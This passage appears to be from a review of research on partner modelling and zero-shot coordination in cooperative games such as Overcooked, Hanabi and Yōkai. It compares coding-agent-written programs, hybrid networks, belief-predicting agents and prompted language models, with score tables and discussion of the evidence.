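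In the simple version, one of GPT-6 Astra's programs models the partner from the informed cook's side. The cook can put markers on three counters, which gives 2³ = 8 patterns, and the program keeps probabilities for different ways the partner might read them. Suppose it gives equal probability to the partner reading a pattern as the first ingredient, the second or nothing. If the partner then starts a dish with the first ingredient, the program assigns this action likelihoods of 0.98, 0.02 and 0.35 under the three readings, so their probabilities become 0.73, 0.01 and 0.26. At each such update it also mixes in 15% of its original probabilities, which lets it follow a partner whose reading changes, much as TALENTS does.

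These models take little computation because there are only two recipes and a few possible signals. Choosing a short list of hypotheses is harder, and the language model does this in advance.

Two cooks who both adapt could keep misunderstanding each other, as Alice and Bob did when each changed their code in response to the other. Some programs reduce this risk by waiting before they adapt. Another of Claude Fable 5.1's programs changes its signal only if the pot has stayed empty for 20 steps, or if the wrong ingredient goes in after the signal has been in place for at least 10 steps. It makes at most four changes per game. While developing this program, the coding agent wrote its own test partners, some of which read signals differently or moved at half speed.

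### Conventions as written text

People who play Hanabi often agree on conventions before they start. One widely used set, the H-group conventions, is available as a written guide. Under its basic rules, players normally discard the oldest card they have had no hint about. A hint about that card can mean that the player should keep it, for instance because it is a 5 or the last copy of a card the team still needs. Most other hints mean that the partner should play a card.

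Chirra and colleagues gave some coding agents the beginner's level of this guide, in a separate folder from the rules of the game. The conventions and rules were therefore separate from the start, whereas Shih and colleagues had to train a network to keep them apart.

The programs then played with unfamiliar partners. These were the Will-Hanabi bot, which members of the Hanabi community wrote to follow the H-group conventions, and bots trained on records of human games. The table shows average scores in two-player Hanabi.

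| Agent | Self-play | Cross-play | With bots trained on human games | With the Will-Hanabi bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-entropy self-play | 24.48 | 24.43 | 11.64 | 4.41 |
| Off-Belief Learning, level 4 | 24.12 | 23.76 | 19.70 | 5.19 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 19.69 | 19.43 | 17.02 | 12.09 |
| GPT-6 Astra with written conventions | 21.53 | 21.11 | 17.87 | 19.98 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 20.55 | 19.50 | 19.34 | 14.87 |
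| Claude Fable 5.1 with written conventions | 21.81 | 20.80 | 18.17 | 20.25 |
| Hybrid, from GPT-6 Astra's programs | 24.28 | 24.14 | 21.75 | 21.97 |
| Hybrid, from Claude Fable 5.1's programs | 24.31 | 23.98 | 20.98 | 21.69 |

The first row shows how misleading ordinary cross-play can be. Agents trained with the high-entropy method scored only 4.41 with a bot that follows a human convention. With the same bot, Claude Fable 5.1's programs scored 14.87 without the guide and 20.25 with it. The bot scored 21.05 with a copy of itself, so little room for improvement remained.

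The guide made no clear difference with the bots trained on human games, possibly because the people in those games may not have followed its rules. It also harmed weaker models. The self-play score of GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller model, fell from 13.8 to 1.5 when it had to turn the guide into code.

Written conventions can also replace nested reasoning. In a three-player move called a finesse, one player gives a hint about a card that isn't playable yet, such as a red 2 when the red stack is empty. The next player works out that the hint makes sense only if they hold the red 1, and plays it without a hint about that card. GPT-6 Astra's programs almost never started a finesse without the guide. With the guide, they started one in 43% of suitable situations and completed it in 32%. Suitable situations arose in fewer than one turn in 200.

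### Using a program to train a network

The programs followed conventions well but scored about 3 points less in self-play than the best neural networks. Chirra and colleagues suggest this is because some belief updates depend on a long history of play and are hard to write as code. A recurrent network, which carries a memory from one turn to the next, can learn to track that history by practising for billions of turns.

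They therefore combined the two. The hybrid is a recurrent network that learns by self-play, with an added penalty for disagreeing with the program:

L = L_self-play + λ × average of [−log π(a_code | history)]

Here a_code is the action the program would take in the same position, and λ is 0.2. If the network gives that action a probability of 0.5, the penalty is 0.2 × 0.69 = 0.14. At a probability of 0.01, the penalty is 0.92. The network can still depart from the program where this gains enough extra points, but when several conventions would work equally well, the penalty favours the program's.

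The hybrids nearly matched the best networks in self-play and cross-play, and had the highest scores with both kinds of unfamiliar partner. They scored higher with the Will-Hanabi bot than the bot did with itself. Their advantage over the programs disappeared with more players. In five-player games with the bot, the hybrid based on GPT-6 Astra's programs scored 20.03, and the programs alone scored 20.91.

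The hybrids' results fit the explanation about long histories but don't establish it. The networks also had far more practice than the programs, which the coding agents revised for at most two hours, so the programs may have been unfinished.

### Did the models already know the games?

A language model's training data may include descriptions of these games, which would give it an advantage over agents trained from scratch. To test for this, Chirra and colleagues asked four models about the benchmarks. GPT-6 Astra could not name any of the six Overcooked V2 kitchens or describe how to coordinate in them, yet its programs beat every earlier method in all six. The two Claude models named all six kitchens, but no model could draw one exactly. In Hanabi, the models earned 83% to 89% of the points for recalling the H-group conventions, but only 42% to 75% for applying them to examples.

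A model's inability to name a kitchen is weak evidence, because it could have learned useful strategies without the name. Two new kitchens provide a better test. GPT-6 Astra's programs scored 66 and 77 there in cross-play, while ordinary self-play agents scored 31 and 36. In self-play, however, the ordinary agents outscored the programs in the first kitchen.

Neither test rules out a more general kind of shared knowledge. Language models learn from much of the same text, so they may choose the same signals, as Schelling's subjects chose Grand Central Station. One of Claude Fable 5.1's programs signals the first recipe by standing on the left and the second by standing on the right, and one of GPT-6 Astra's also starts with a code based on position. This could help explain why programs written by different companies' models worked well together. In every version of Overcooked V2 and Yōkai,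 they scored higher than the best earlier method did in its own cross-play.

Chirra and colleagues point out that people working with strangers also rely on a common understanding of what actions mean. It is still unknown whether people share enough of the models' understanding to coordinate with the programs, because no people played with them.

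## Tests of whether modelling the partner improves coordination

Some of the programs that coding agents wrote kept beliefs about their partners and coordinated well with strangers, but their scores don't show how much the beliefs contributed. Running the same agent with and without a model of its partner is more informative. Researchers have done this with trained networks, where the partner model usually helped, and with prompted language models, where it often made coordination worse.

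### Adding a partner model to trained networks

A common way to prepare an agent for unfamiliar partners is to train one network with a pool of simulated partners. Ni and colleagues argue that such a network tends to learn a compromise that works moderately well with everybody. Their method, Theory of Mind-based Best Response Selection (TBS), trains several specialists and picks one during play.

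1. Measure how similar the training partners are. The similarity of two pairs is the sum of their two cross-play scores divided by the sum of their self-play scores. In the signalling game, two codes that agree on only two of the four numbers score 0 in cross-play, so their similarity is 0.
2. Sort similar partners into groups and train one specialist for each group.
3. For each group, train a network to predict what a partner will do next, such as fetching an onion from a particular pile. Train one more network on the partners from all the groups.
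4. During play, use the specialist for the group whose network has agreed most closely so far with the general one.

In the last step, TBS compares each group's predictions with those of the general network, rather than with the partner's real actions as Bayes' rule would.

Ni and colleagues trained TBS with ten partners in each of seven Overcooked kitchens and tested it with ten new ones. It did at least as well as a single general policy in six of the kitchens when the cooks could see everything, and in all seven when their view was limited. When the number of training partners in the most difficult kitchen was increased from 5 to 75, both methods improved, but TBS improved more. In the signalling game, the two did about equally well with a small pool of partners, but TBS did better as the pool grew.

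Choosing a specialist without the prediction networks lowered the score, so the choice matters. The results are weaker evidence that the agent has to infer intentions, because networks that predicted only the partner's next basic move, out of six, did nearly as well as networks that distinguished 44 intentions. TBS also had more training. Ni and colleagues list 40 million training steps for a best-response agent, so three specialists together would have had about three times as much as one general policy. All the partners were simulated.

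Yang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner*, studied agents that often lose sight of each other. In their version of the cooking game Burrito, each cook sees only the 7 × 7 grid of squares around it. Their agent, PIP, builds on GAMMA, a method that generates training partners from latent codes. PIP trains the partner-generating network on what both cooks saw, which makes the training partners more varied. It also adds a separate belief network that uses only the agent's own observations to estimate where the partner is and what it will do.

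They trained a new agent for each combination of these parts and tested it in an open kitchen with 12 unfamiliar partners.

| More varied training partners | Predicts the partner's actions | Predicts the partner's location | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | 163 |
| No | Yes | Yes | 183 |
| Yes | No | No | 182 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 211 |
| Yes | No | Yes | 213 |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 249 |

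With the more varied training partners, predicting both actions and location added 67 points. With the less varied ones it added 20, which could be due to chance. A belief network may therefore help little if the partners it learned from were too alike.

The belief network needs little computation during play because the agent doesn't run a planner for each hypothesis. It raised the time for a batch of 64 decisions from 1.13 to 2.05 milliseconds. Training is more demanding because it requires the partner's true positions and later actions. A simulator records these automatically, but they may be difficult to collect from real partners.

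In a further test, 66 people played with PIP, GAMMA and a variant of GAMMA that searches for difficult training partners. They earned the most with PIP and ranked it first most often. PIP differed from its rivals in both additions, so this comparison doesn't show how much the beliefs helped people.

### Asking language models to predict their partner

A language model can predict its partner without any special training, since the prompt can simply ask for a prediction. Szlatincsán, Ziliotto and colleagues (2026), in *Observe, Share, or Predict?*, tested this in simulated homes. Two copies of the same model controlled a robot and a simulated person, who had to complete household tasks such as moving plates to the kitchen. They could not send each other messages. The researchers switched three features on and off independently:

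- **Seeing the partner:** while the two are in the same room, each receives a short description of what the other is doing, such as picking up an apple.
- **Sharing object knowledge:** when they are in the same room, each learns where the objects known to the other are.
- **Predicting the partner:** each writes down the partner's next action before choosing its own.

Four models attempted 1,000 tasks with each of the eight combinations. The table shows the percentage they completed when they did not share object knowledge.

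| Model | Neither | Sees the partner | Predicts the partner | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.9 | 58.8 | 55.0 | 56.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76.0 | 76.2 | 72.9 | 72.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 80.4 | 81.2 | 76.0 | 79.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 82.3 | 83.6 | 75.2 | 78.4 |

Prediction lowered the success rate in 15 of 16 comparisons, including those with shared object knowledge. Each combination ran only once, so a difference of a point or two means little by itself, but such a consistent pattern would rarely arise by chance. Seeing the partner hardly changed the success rate, but it reduced unnecessary rearranging of objects for all four models, from 38% to 28% of actions for DeepSeek.

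Even the best predictor, Llama 3.1 70B, got the type of next action right only about 35% of the time, and it often got the object wrong as well. Szlatincsán and colleagues suggest that agents left jobs undone because they expected their partner to do them.

A simple calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose an agent wastes 1 unit of effort if it does a job its partner also does, and loses 5 units if neither does the job. If the partner will do the job with probability p, the agent loses 5 × (1 − p) units on average by leaving it and p units by doing it, so it should leave the job only if p is above 5/6. If the agent predicts that the partner will do the job, and such predictions are right half the time, it loses 2.5 units on average by trusting the prediction and 0.5 by doing the job anyway.

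The results fit this explanation. Prediction reduced unnecessary rearranging in 11 of the 16 comparisons even as success fell, so the agents were getting out of each other's way too readily. Seeing the partner and sharing object knowledge made DeepSeek's predictions more accurate, and its loss from predicting shrank from 7.1 to 2.4 percentage points. The Llama models showed no such trend.

Other causes are possible. The request for a prediction came with a list of the partner's possible actions, which made the prompt longer. The models could write at most 250 tokens at each step, so writing a prediction may have left less room to plan. None of the four models was among the strongest available in October 2026, and a stronger one might predict well enough to benefit.

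### Two copies of the same model

Prediction has a further weakness when the partner is a copy. In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave two copies of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a mid-sized open-weight model, eight targets to collect within ten steps. The copies chose at the same time and could not communicate. Some targets could be collected only if one copy chose the target and the other chose something else, and others only if both copies chose the same target in the same step.

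If the two copies choose targets with the same probabilities, they will struggle to divide the targets, however well they reason. With eight targets left, they pick the same one with probability at least 1/8. Each successful step removes two targets, so the chance of finishing in the minimum of four steps is at most 7/8 × 5/6 × 3/4 × 1/2, or about 27%.

Predicting the partner doesn't remove the symmetry, because the copies can keep switching together, like the two diners who reasoned at the same level. Yuan and colleagues' method, Theory of Scene, instead labels one copy Leader and the other Follower, and instructs each to work out from the scene whether a target needs one agent or both. Both copies put the targets in the same order. If the targets need both agents, the copies take the first one together. Otherwise, each takes the part of the list assigned to its label.

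The table shows the percentage of games in which the copies collected everything. All four versions had the Leader and Follower labels.

| Agent | Targets to divide | Targets to share | Both kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No partner model | 40.7 | 96.7 | 56.7 |
| Predicts the partner | 72.7 | 86.7 | 54.0 |
| Predicts the partner and considers the division of labour | 88.7 | 68.7 | 78.7 |
| Theory of Scene | 99.3 | 100.0 | 99.3 |

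Predicting a partner's target helped the copies when they had to divide the targets but hurt when they had to share them. Yet the predictions were correct only about 30% of the time when targets had to be divided, compared with more than 90% when targets had to be shared, a task the copies did well without predicting.

The third row is the fairest comparison with Theory of Scene, because that agent had the same instructions about the division of labour but still chose its action in response to a prediction. It did worse than Theory of Scene in all three settings, though the two were almost equal in Overcooked. Averaged over six levels of difficulty in that game, the agent that only predicted its partner produced 41% more than the agent with no partner model. The agent that also considered the division of labour produced 66% more, and Theory of Scene produced 67% more.

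Theory of Scene is in effect a convention, and the instructions partly supply it. In the main tests both copies received the same instructions, so they had little to discover about each other. The method tolerates some differences in what the copies see. When one copy saw the list of targets in reverse, Theory of Scene still succeeded in 93% of games with shared targets, while the agent that predicted its partner succeeded in 1%. Pairing it with a partner that follows a different convention would be a harder test.

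### How much depends on hidden information

A belief about the partner should be most useful when the agent can't see what the partner is doing. To test this, Yang and colleagues blanked out only the belief network's signal in the fully trained PIP agent. They divided the 12 partners into four groups by how often each was out of sight. Blanking the signal lowered the reward in every group, and lowered it most in the group that was out of sight most often.

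The signal had little effect on the agent's actions while the partner was in view. The effect grew after the partner disappeared, then faded once the partner had been gone so long that the agent could infer little about it. Blanking the signal probably exaggerates its value, because the agent had learned to rely on it during training. Agents trained without beliefs from the start had not learned this reliance, and they also did worse.

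But hidden positions can't be the whole explanation. When Yang and colleagues repeated the training with an agent that could see the entire kitchen, PIP scored 256 and GAMMA scored 143, a larger lead than before. A cook walking towards the counter in full view may still be about to do any of several things. Similarly, when Szlatincsán and colleagues gave the two Llama models complete knowledge of the house and its objects, 94% of the smaller model's unnecessary rearranging and 86% of the larger one's remained. Prediction still lowered their success rates.

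Hidden information can also make beliefs about a partner less reliable. In Yōkai, a player privately looks at two cards and moves one. If Alice sees Bob look at a card she knows is blue, then at a second card, and put the first next to the second, she can conclude that the second is blue too. Her conclusion depends on Bob having moved the card because the colours match. If he was clearing a space, the second card may not be blue.

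The scoring rewards players who trust such inferences. A team can end the game early, and if the cards are correctly grouped, it earns 5 points for every hint card still face down. If they are not, it earns nothing or loses points. Ruhdorfer and colleagues found that with unfamiliar partners, trained agents were worse at judging when to end the game and had weaker internal representations of beliefs. The methods they tested included Off-Belief Learning, which has an explicit belief network, so having one did not prevent the problem. The programs written by coding agents later scored much higher with unfamiliar partners in the same game.

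The weaker beliefs may have caused the lower scores, but an unfamiliar partner could have caused both. Either way, these findings show why a belief network that works with its training partners needs to be tested separately with unfamiliar ones.

### Control over who does what

Modelling the partner can improve the score only if different partners call for different actions. One way to ensure that they do is to let the agent assign the work. In *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025) trained a recurrent network to play Overcooked for reward alone, with no component for modelling its partner. The simulated partners differed in how fast they could prepare ingredients and serve soup. The agent could use an extra action to tell its partner which of the two jobs to do.

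The agent learned to give partners more of the job they were faster at, including partners whose speeds it had not encountered in training. It produced more soup than an agent trained with a single partner or an agent without a memory. Halfway through some games, the researchers replaced a partner who was quick at handling ingredients with one who was quick at serving. Production recovered as the agent gave the new partner the serving job.

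Mon-Williams and colleagues tested what the agent remembered by training a linear probe, which estimates the partner's speed from a weighted sum of the numbers in the network's memory. At the start of a game, the probe's estimates were no better than those of a probe trained on random numbers, but they became more accurate as the agent watched its partner work.

The researchers then trained another agent with equally varied partners but no control over the partners' jobs. The probe was much less accurate for this agent, and less accurate even than for the agent trained with a single partner. But the probe's accuracy still rose during the game, so the "only" in the paper's title is too strong. The information may still have been useful to the agent, for example in deciding which job to do itself.

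A probe can show that a network's memory contains information but not that the network uses it. The way the agent assigned jobs is better evidence of use. A stronger test would be to alter the memory directly and check whether the assignments change, much as blanking PIP's signal changed its actions. The partner model is also simple, since the agent needs to know only two speeds and nothing about its partner's beliefs.

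Mon-Williams and colleagues also trained agents that could see only their own square and what they were holding. These blind agents averaged 9.4 soups per game, compared with 5.8 for a similar agent trained with one partner and 1.1 for one without memory. The researchers interpret this as evidence that even blind agents model their partners. The scores alone are weaker evidence than the probe, because a blind agent needs its memory for much more than tracking its partner.

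### Learned and prompted predictions

Partner models mostly helped the trained networks and often did not help the prompted language models, but training alone doesn't explain the difference. Yang and colleagues added a simpler form of prediction to GAMMA by training the network that chooses actions to also predict the partner's location and current action. Reward fell from 163 to 89, and enlarging the network did not fix this.

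PIP trains its belief network only to predict the partner, and training for reward can't alter that network. A separate network chooses actions. It receives a summary of the beliefs and a measure of how uncertain the agent is about the partner's location, and learns how much weight to give them. A prompted agent that writes down one predicted action has no such measure and has not learned how often its predictions are wrong.

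ToM2Vec, from the section on approximations that need less computation, allows a closer comparison because it starts from the same language model as the methods it was tested against. In Overcooked, training that model to describe its partner's reasoning in words helped little more than prompting did, while training it to use latent tokens helped several times as much. In that test, the form of the prediction therefore mattered more than whether the model was trained to make it.

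Researchers have not yet varied visibility, control over the work and the form of the prediction in a single experiment. They could do so in PIP's kitchen by changing how far the cooks can see and letting one of them assign jobs in some games. Language models could state a probability for each of the partner's possible actions instead of naming a single action. If prompted predictions are harmful because they are overconfident, predicting should harm coordination less when agents use these probabilities, even if their best guesses are no more accurate.
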